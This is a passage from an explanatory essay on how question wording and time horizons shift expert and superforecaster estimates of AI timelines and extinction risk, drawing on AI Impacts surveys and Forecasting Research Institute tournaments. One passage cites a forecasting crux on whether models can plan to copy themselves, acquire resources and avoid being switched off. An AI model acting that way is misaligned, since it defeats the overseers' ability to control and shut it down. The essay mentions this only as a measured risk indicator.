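The experiments on everyday risks tested students, motorists and physicians, but AI Impacts has tested AI researchers. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, it gave random groups different wordings of the same questions about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

### How the surveys worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which closely followed the design of the first. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It emailed 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two of the conferences,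 and 738 people (17%) took part. AI Impacts says the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher. The group ran another survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they don't seem to have appeared since.

A low response rate can make the forecasts unrepresentative of the field. It is much less of a problem for comparing wordings, because respondents were randomly assigned to them.

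For questions about when AI would reach a milestone, half of the respondents got the fixed-years format throughout (10, 20 and 50 years), and the other half got the fixed-probabilities format (10%, 50% and 90%). One important question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from 2016 that AI Impacts kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.

Each answer therefore consisted of three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This smooth curve rises from zero towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine its shape. They then averaged the curves and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline forecast. AI has since advanced much faster than most of these forecasts implied, so the dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the gaps between wordings are still good evidence about how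 researchers answer such questions.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The best-known forecast concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for the 875 researchers in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years for the 837 in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

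The size of this disagreement is clearer if we assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of HLMI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, never changes. A 50% chance within 17 years then implies a 75% chance within 34 years, because half of the remaining 50% falls in the second 17 years. The fixed-years group put the chance within 34 years at 50%. Their answers imply a hazard of about 2% a year, compared with about 4% for the other group.

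Technologies probably don't arrive at a constant hazard, but a different assumption would not reconcile the two groups, because equivalent formats should produce the same answers however the hazard changes over time. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the groups were large and three surveys found the same result. At least one of the formats therefore distorts the answers.

Switching the question format moved the 2023 forecast for HLMI by 17 years, which is more than the real change of opinion between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The combined forecast moved 13 years closer over that period, from 2060 to 2047, as OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the public began to take much more notice of AI.

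The date of 2047 is a compromise, since Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight. The fixed-probabilities format alone would have given about 2040, and the fixed-years format about 2057. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in the paper's preprint that they did not know which format was more accurate. Rapid progress since then favours the earlier dates, but almost anything that led researchers to give earlier dates would have looked accurate over this period. The fixed-probabilities format could be called generally better only if it also did well on events that came late or never came.

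### What could explain the gap

The curve fitting doesn't seem to explain the gap. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, when Adamczewski used curves that matched all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

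The table shows the median researcher's raw answers in each format, before any curve fitting. Each answer pairs a probability of HLMI with a number of years into the future.

| Probability of HLMI | Fixed-probabilities format | Fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | Not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | Not asked |

The waits are twice as long in the fixed-years format at both levels that can be compared. A few unusual answers don't explain the gap. The most sceptical 15% of the fixed-probabilities group expected to wait at least 20 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, compared with at least 40 years for the most sceptical 15% of the fixed-years group. The gap was smaller among the 15% who expected HLMI soonest, who gave it an even chance within seven years in one format and within ten in the other.

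The difference between the formats was even larger for some occupations. The median researcher in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 20 years. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% within that time.

Another possible cause is anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number the person has just seen. Researchers in the fixed-years format saw the numbers 10, 20 and 40, and someone who expected HLMI in five years might have given a later date after reading them. The survey's other broad question allows a test of this. It asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median researcher put an even chance of FAOL 70 years away. The fixed-years format offered only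 10, 20 and 50 years, so anchoring on those numbers should have made FAOL seem closer. But it seemed further away in that format, where the median researcher gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, while the other group's median reached 10% after 40.

A similar prediction follows from partition dependence, the tendency for probability judgments to depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. People seem to start by giving each option an equal share and then adjust too little. Three dates divide the future into four parts: the first ten years, the next ten, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. Equal shares would give HLMI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40.

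The fixed-probabilities group's answers were already close to equal shares. Drawing straight lines between its medians gives 23%, 50% and 77% for the same three dates. If the fixed-years group began with the same beliefs, a pull towards equal shares would have left its answers almost unchanged, but its medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. For FAOL, partition dependence should have raised the fixed-years probabilities, but they were lower. Partition dependence may still influence the answers, but something else must explain why the fixed-years format gives lower probabilities.

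Some respondents misunderstood the fixed-years questions. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the period grew longer, which is impossible. Some of these people's probabilities also added up to exactly 100%, so they had probably split 100% between separate periods, as though "within 20 years" meant "between 10 and 20 years from now". Someone who did this with rising numbers, such as 20%, 30% and 50%, could have passed the checks. The survey would then have recorded a 50% chance within 40 years when the person meant 100%.

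This mistake would make forecasts too late, which fits the evidence. However, "within ten years" covers the same period on either reading, and the gap already appears at ten years, where the fixed-years median was 10% and the other group's answers imply about 23%. Misreading may widen the gap at later dates, but it can't fully explain it.

The fixed-probabilities format may lead people to take the event for granted, because asking how many years it will take to reach a 90% chance seems to imply that the chance will get there. By contrast, a researcher asked for the probability of HLMI within the next ten years can type a low number. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities questions could write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years, but Adamczewski's averages imply that only about four of the 875 researchers did so for a 90% chance of HLMI, and none for a 50% chance. The format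 also labelled 10% as "a small chance", which may have prompted people to think of the earliest conceivable date for HLMI.

This explanation fits the direction of the gap for both HLMI and FAOL, but nobody appears to have tested it. One test would be to ask researchers first whether they ever expect the probability to reach 50%, then see whether they give later dates. Another would be to keep the fixed-years format but randomly vary the years offered. If researchers gave a lower probability for 20 years when the other options were 50 and 100 than when they were 5 and 10, the choice of years would be affecting their answers.

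### Tasks and occupations

Changing the description of the milestone affected the forecasts even more than changing the format. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. On that reading, FAOL must arrive no later than HLMI. But Grace and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to framing, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways.

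Only researchers asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who expected a war or an economic collapse to halt progress could therefore give FAOL a later date without being inconsistent. But the combined forecasts give FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI slightly more than 50%. For disruption to explain that whole gap, researchers would have to be very pessimistic and see about a 60% chance that it blocks progress by then.

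The questions that came just before may matter more. Researchers in the FAOL group, unlike those in the HLMI group, first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in science and healthcare. Thinking about the hardest case may have made them more aware of the obstacles to automating everything.

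Respondents may also have understood the definitions differently. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some people thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though both definitions were limited to feasibility. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same introduction and change only the word "tasks" to "occupations". That experiment would still test the wording of the event rather than its time horizon, so the 69-year gap can't count as evidence of horizon framing.

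The survey can, however, be used to check Robin Hanson's proposal to ask researchers how far their own subfield has come, instead of asking about AI in general. Researchers named the area they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each person estimated, the median wait would be 19 years. This is close to the 24 years in the combined HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

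The calculation is rough because the median respondent had spent only five years in their area and most thought progress had sped up. But the narrower, more familiar question did not produce the much later dates that Hanson expected.

Readers mostly see only the earlier of the two headline dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had already warned in *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post announcing the previous survey's findings, that its headline "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

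With a combined date, nobody can pick the version they prefer. But if researchers understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either.

### Extinction with and without a time limit

The 2023 survey also varied the time horizon of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Half the respondents estimated the risk from AI advances with no time limit, and a quarter estimated it for the next 100 years. The remaining quarter estimated the risk from people's inability to control advanced AI, also with no time limit. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with the averages in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

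| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The time limit did not change the median, but the other two measures moved in the expected direction. The paper's appendix includes no statistical test of the difference. The published percentages give a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points for the six-point drop in the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be very small.

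The difference between the means would have been far larger if the researchers had assumed a constant hazard, since any risk that continues at the same rate forever eventually reaches 100%. Taken at face value, the means imply 14.4 percentage points of risk in the next 100 years and 1.8 points in all the time after that.

This view is reasonable if the danger comes with the arrival of HLMI. Suppose HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, carries the same extinction risk whenever it arrives, and is the only source of extinction risk from AI. The combined forecast gave HLMI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2110, so at least 80% of the total risk should fall within the next 100 years. If the total risk is 16.2%, the risk over those 100 years should be at least 13%, and the researchers' mean estimate for that period was 14.4%.

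The same calculation gives a different result with the FAOL dates. The researchers gave FAOL only an even chance of arriving by 2116. If the danger came with FAOL, slightly more than half of the risk would fall within the century, and the estimate should have dropped to between 8% and 9%. Whether the researchers' answers were coherent therefore depends partly on which of their inconsistent timelines we use.

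Horizon insensitivity fits the results equally well. If most respondents skipped over the words "within the next 100 years" and only a few lowered their estimates because of them, the averages would also fall slightly. A third possibility is that respondents to the open-ended question assumed a horizon of their own. The question didn't say "ever", so someone thinking about the next few decades, or their children's lifetime, might reasonably give the same answer to both versions.

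Asking about a much shorter period would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher who ties the danger to HLMI, and gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, should give a far lower risk for the next ten years than for the century, while one who ignores the period would give nearly the same figure for both. Asking a separate group about extinction after the next 100 years would also help. If their mean answer were 10% rather than about 2%, the small gap in the survey could not reflect a settled belief that the danger will soon pass.

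Other features of the questions seem to have affected the estimates at least as much as the time limit did. Extinction caused by people losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate was higher, and its mean was about three percentage points higher. Naming a cause may have brought a particular scenario to mind, as in the experiments where the parts of an event seemed more likely than the whole. However, the difference in the share of respondents who gave at least 10% is small enough to be due to chance.

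The discrepancy is larger with a question that nearly everyone answered. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% that researchers gave in the separate extinction questions, even though "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as much and HLMI was assumed to exist.

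Partition dependence correctly predicts the direction of this difference. An equal split gives each of five categories 20%, but gives each answer to a yes-or-no question 50%. If people start from these figures and adjust too little, they should give a higher estimate for extinction when asked about it on its own. But this was not a controlled comparison. The outcomes were worded differently, and some respondents may have put severe disempowerment in the category "on balance bad". Having to make five numbers add up to 100% might also have made people think harder about the good outcomes.

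### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

When researchers saw two time horizons together, they gave very different answers for each. Two questions asked how likely an outcome was within two years and within thirty years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). For a dramatic increase in the rate of technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, the median answers among 298 researchers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians among 282 researchers were 10% and 60%.

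The answers were also stable. Grace and colleagues report the same medians for 2016, except that the 30-year figure for vastly superhuman AI was 50%. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that four groups of experts questioned in 2012 and 2013 also expected a fairly quick transition, with superintelligence following HLMI in less than 30 years.

The increases are large but smaller than a constant yearly chance would produce. With a constant yearly chance, 20% in two years would become 96% in thirty, and 10% would become 79%. The answers were 80% and 60%, which suggests that the yearly chance is highest soon after HLMI. This is sensible because if a feedback loop in AI research is going to speed up progress, it should start early. Disagreement among the researchers would also make the combined yearly chance fall over time.

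So AI researchers can take account of a time horizon, but they may not have done so in the extinction question. Each person here saw both periods, with two blanks one below the other, so the period was the obvious difference and anyone who typed the same number twice would notice, whereas the researchers who estimated extinction within 100 years never saw the version without a limit. The questions also differ in subject and in the periods they compare, and the change from 100 years to no limit matters little if the danger arrives with HLMI.

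A fair comparison would ask every group about the same event. AI Impacts could randomly assign researchers to answer only the two-year question, only the thirty-year question, or both. If the groups that saw a single question also gave 10% and 60%, researchers would be taking the period into account without being prompted by the other question. If those groups' answers were much closer together, asking both questions together would explain part of the large increase.

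### Whether the survey exaggerates the risk

Critics of the survey say its design makes AI researchers look more worried about extinction than they are. AI Impacts has published replies to the most common complaints, some about who answers the survey and others about what the answers mean.

AI Impacts disputes the complaint that a survey about extinction attracts people who already fear it and drives others away. It says its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had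 no obvious reason to seek out such a survey, and their median was also 5%.

This is a good answer to the claim that a small group of activists produced the result, but it can't exclude a milder bias, since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. Comparisons with a sample of these people showed, for example, that women and people in industry were less likely to respond. But so were researchers in Asia, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

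Another complaint is that people who answer 5% rarely think in probabilities and use the number as a polite way of saying "almost certainly not". Another group's respondents gave far lower estimates after seeing example odds for rare events, which strengthened this concern. AI Impacts points out that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it is hard to see how all of those answers could be misstatements of tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject did not give lower numbers. Their median for the extinction questions was 9%, although they may have thought about the subject because they were already concerned about the risk.

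These arguments make it unlikely that the typical researcher considered the risk negligible. They are much less useful for deciding whether the figure should be 2%, 5% or 15%, and AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are often unreliable and inconsistent across framings.

AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but concedes that some respondents' comments suggest they had something other than extinction in mind. Reports that shorten this outcome to "the risk of extinction" can therefore mislead. Reports can also mislead by leaving out the time horizon. About three-quarters of the respondents gave their estimate without any time limit, so readers who take the median of 5% as a forecast for the next few decades are assuming a deadline that those researchers were not given.

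## Forecasting tournaments that asked about several horizons

AI Impacts' survey took researchers about 16 minutes, so haste may explain some of its inconsistencies. Forecasting tournaments give people much longer. Participants write out their reasons, read other people's, revise their numbers and get scores for the questions that resolve. In the best-known tournament on threats to humanity, participants made forecasts for both near and distant dates, so their answers show how disagreement about AI changed with the horizon.

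### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They considered 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. Superforecasters and experts later exchanged arguments and had incentives to be persuasive.

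The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions about the next three years, the next ten, and 30 years or more. The last date in the questions about extinction was 2100.

Nobody in 2022 could reward a forecaster for being right about 2100. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers partly addressed this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say.

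The table shows the forecasts for 2100. The AI rows compare superforecasters with AI experts, and the other rows compare them with experts of all kinds. The figures for all causes come from Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the Institute's research director.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
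|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave a catastrophe from any cause about twice the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction from AI about eight times the probability.

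### Close in the short run, far apart in the long run

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that superforecasters and experts often agreed about AI in the near future. Superforecasters predicted that 2035 would be the year an AI first won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts predicted 2030. It happened in July 2025. But the two groups disagreed widely about extinction, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

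In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues consider two accounts of why so much debate achieved so little. In the first, participants are Bayesians, who revise their beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants and so should have moved closer together as they shared what they knew. In the second, people mainly look for evidence that supports what they already think, and they do this more freely when a bad score is less likely to embarrass them. A forecast for 2024 can be checked within two years, but most of the participants will be dead before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. Karger and colleagues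 think the worried participants' forecasts fit the second account better.

If they are right, a distant horizon does distort judgments about AI, but for a different reason than in construal-level theory. Experts would give extreme answers about 2100 because those answers have no consequences for them, however vividly they imagine the date. The same should be true of people who give very low answers, since they can say 0.0001% for 2100 with just as little fear of being corrected.

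However, disagreement can grow with the horizon even if everybody is reasoning well. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 0.38%, and both assume a constant hazard. Their estimates for 2030 would be 0.31% and 0.04%. The first person's estimate is about eight times the second's at either date, but the gap between them is 0.3 percentage points for 2030 and 2.6 for 2100. They disagree about the hazard by the same amount throughout, but a comparison in percentage points would make them seem to nearly agree about the near future and disagree about the distant one.

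A belief about timing would have an even stronger effect. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2045, and thinks it has a 25% chance of killing everyone, should put the risk of extinction at roughly 0% by 2024 and 25% by 2100. Their forecasts would be extreme only at long range, even if they had no fear of embarrassment.

The short-range and long-range questions also differed in subject. Many of the short-range ones were about test scores or prices, and two people can agree on these while disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous. The relative gap was large when a short-range question came closer to that dispute. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%, a ninefold difference that is about as big as the one over extinction by 2100.

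The mistake about other people's forecasts is harder to explain by reasonable beliefs, but the lack of feedback doesn't explain it well either. The organisers could check those predictions within months, and reciprocal scoring gave participants a reason to get them right. The worried participants may have assumed, as people often do, that others shared their opinions, or they may have overestimated how persuasive their arguments would be.

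The tournament can't separate these explanations, because the prospect of a score, the date and often the subject all changed together. A better test would use one question about one date, such as the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2030. The organisers could tell a random half of the forecasters that their scores will be published in 2031, and the other half that nobody will ever see theirs. If the most worried forecasters gave higher estimates in the second group than in the first, that would be good evidence for Karger and colleagues' account.

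### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the results in December 2025. The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people in a "concerned" group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The Institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the medians describe the two camps rather than the whole field.

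The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small convergence had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

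At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main problem.

### A longer period and a wider outcome

At one participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. The groups nearly agreed, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said both groups were concerned about AI risk but strongly disagreed about its timing.

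But the set of outcomes changed along with the period. The wider set covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 on a scale of how people rate their lives. An AI-assisted dictatorship that made most people miserable for a decade might count, though it would be nothing like an existential catastrophe.

If the annual risk were constant, the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years would imply about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. Judging by the headline figures alone, either they expected most of the danger to come after 2100, or most of their 30% came from harms that humanity would survive.

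Fortunately, Rosenberg and colleagues also report how much of the wider risk each group expected before 2100, which allows one change at a time.

| AI outcome and period | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Wider set of harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider set of harms by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

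Widening the outcome while keeping the period fixed raised the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 7.6%. Hardly any of that 7.6% seems to come from extinction, since their medians for the different ways AI could cause extinction by 2100 were between 0.01% and 0.03%. They gave a 4% chance to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, twice the concerned group's figure.

Widening the outcome removes most of the disagreement between the groups when it is measured as a ratio, but increases it when it is measured in percentage points. Only the longer period brings the groups closer in percentage points.

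The concerned group expected almost all of the wider risk before 2100, with only 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% for the same periods. The sceptics' answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.10% before 2100, 0.14% in the 22nd century and 0.03% afterwards. So they expected the risk of these harms to last much longer than the concerned group did, but they didn't expect the 21st century to be especially safe. These figures are rough, because they are medians from 11 people. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. Medians from separate questions can differ from the overall median in this way even if each person's answers are consistent.

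The comparison still lacks the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as before, by 3023. At a constant yearly risk, the sceptics' 0.12% would grow to about 1.5%. An answer near that would mean that they considered such a catastrophe very unlikely in any century, and that the near-agreement over a thousand years was mostly about lesser harms. If they answered 15% instead, it would mean that they took the danger of extinction seriously but expected it late. At least one sceptic leaned towards this second view, saying their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century because it would take time for such an AI to be built, become misaligned and then kill everyone.

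Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said "never".

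Sceptics had several reasons to expect a delay of centuries. Some important tasks might continue to need people, as happened with driverless cars, and machines might take much longer to master physical work than mental work. Societies might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

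Part of the 405-year gap may come from the question's wording. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues' *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two people who expect the same future could give dates centuries apart if they answered that question differently. Greenblatt also thought human extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, so the outcome a question asks about matters for worried forecasters as well as sceptics.

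Timing therefore explains only part of the dispute. Many sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and doubted that an AI would want to. Even for a disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100, their median forecast was 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%. Rodriguez therefore went too far in the interview by suggesting that sceptics lack confidence that things will go well and merely expect trouble to take longer.

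"By 2100" is a legitimate period to ask about, and nothing in these answers shows that it distorted anyone's estimate. Readers make a mistake, however, when they treat a low figure for 2100 as an opinion about AI in general. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was "a high risk".

### What could change their minds by 2030

If the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years, it would soon be clear which group was right. The project therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Staff and participants came up with about 250. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe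 would be if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make working plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap. If testers didn't find them by the deadline, which both participants thought more likely than not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Weighing the two possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage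 point, or roughly 5% of its size.

Simple arithmetic partly explains what looks like a very poor result for eight weeks' work. A person who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also think it more than 10% likely that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%. The sceptics could therefore expect to move only a little, however open-minded they were. Participants also considered each crux only on its own, though several surprising events together might move them much further.

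Other results would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while most of the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. But the concerned participants thought this unlikely, and they would become somewhat more worried if it didn't happen. For the median pair, the expected disagreement grew by about 10%.

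Most of the dispute about 2100 therefore does not come from disagreement about 2030. A survey that asked only about the next few years would miss most of what these people disagree about.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the total number of questions as 172, presumably because many of the 59 questions had several dates.

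AI improved faster than both groups had expected. On four measures of progress, including the mathematics olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they hadn't underestimated all technology.

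Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

The Institute then checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can support their case by pointing to a better record. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because a modest link could easily go unnoticed. The groups' average scores differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and luck plays a large part in anyone's score on 38 questions.

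More recent forecasts about AI have followed the same pattern. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

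Some of the least accurate forecasts were long-range ones. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

Some forecasts looked only about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one such survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

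Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well elsewhere have led top forecasters to underestimate its progress every year. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. One reason for doubt is that these errors aren't independent. If AI as a whole advances faster than people expect, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once, so many failed forecasts may result from one mistake about speed. Todd describes making this kind of mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

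This should lower our confidence in the superforecasters' estimates for 2100 to the extent that they rely on slow progress, as in the argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI. But the sceptics in the collaboration had already given powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by then. Raising this to 100%, with nothing else changed, would move their estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%. An earlier arrival would matter more, because it would leave more of the century for something to go wrong. Their doubts about whether AI would want to kill everyone, or be able to, don't depend on speed in the same way, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about them.

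There is little evidence about forecasts over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on human forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation from past rates, at least on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than forecasts over two years or less. When the next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, 70 years before the extinction questions do, researchers will be able to check whether the people who were right about two or three years ahead were also right about eight.

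## Risk rankings and safety research agendas

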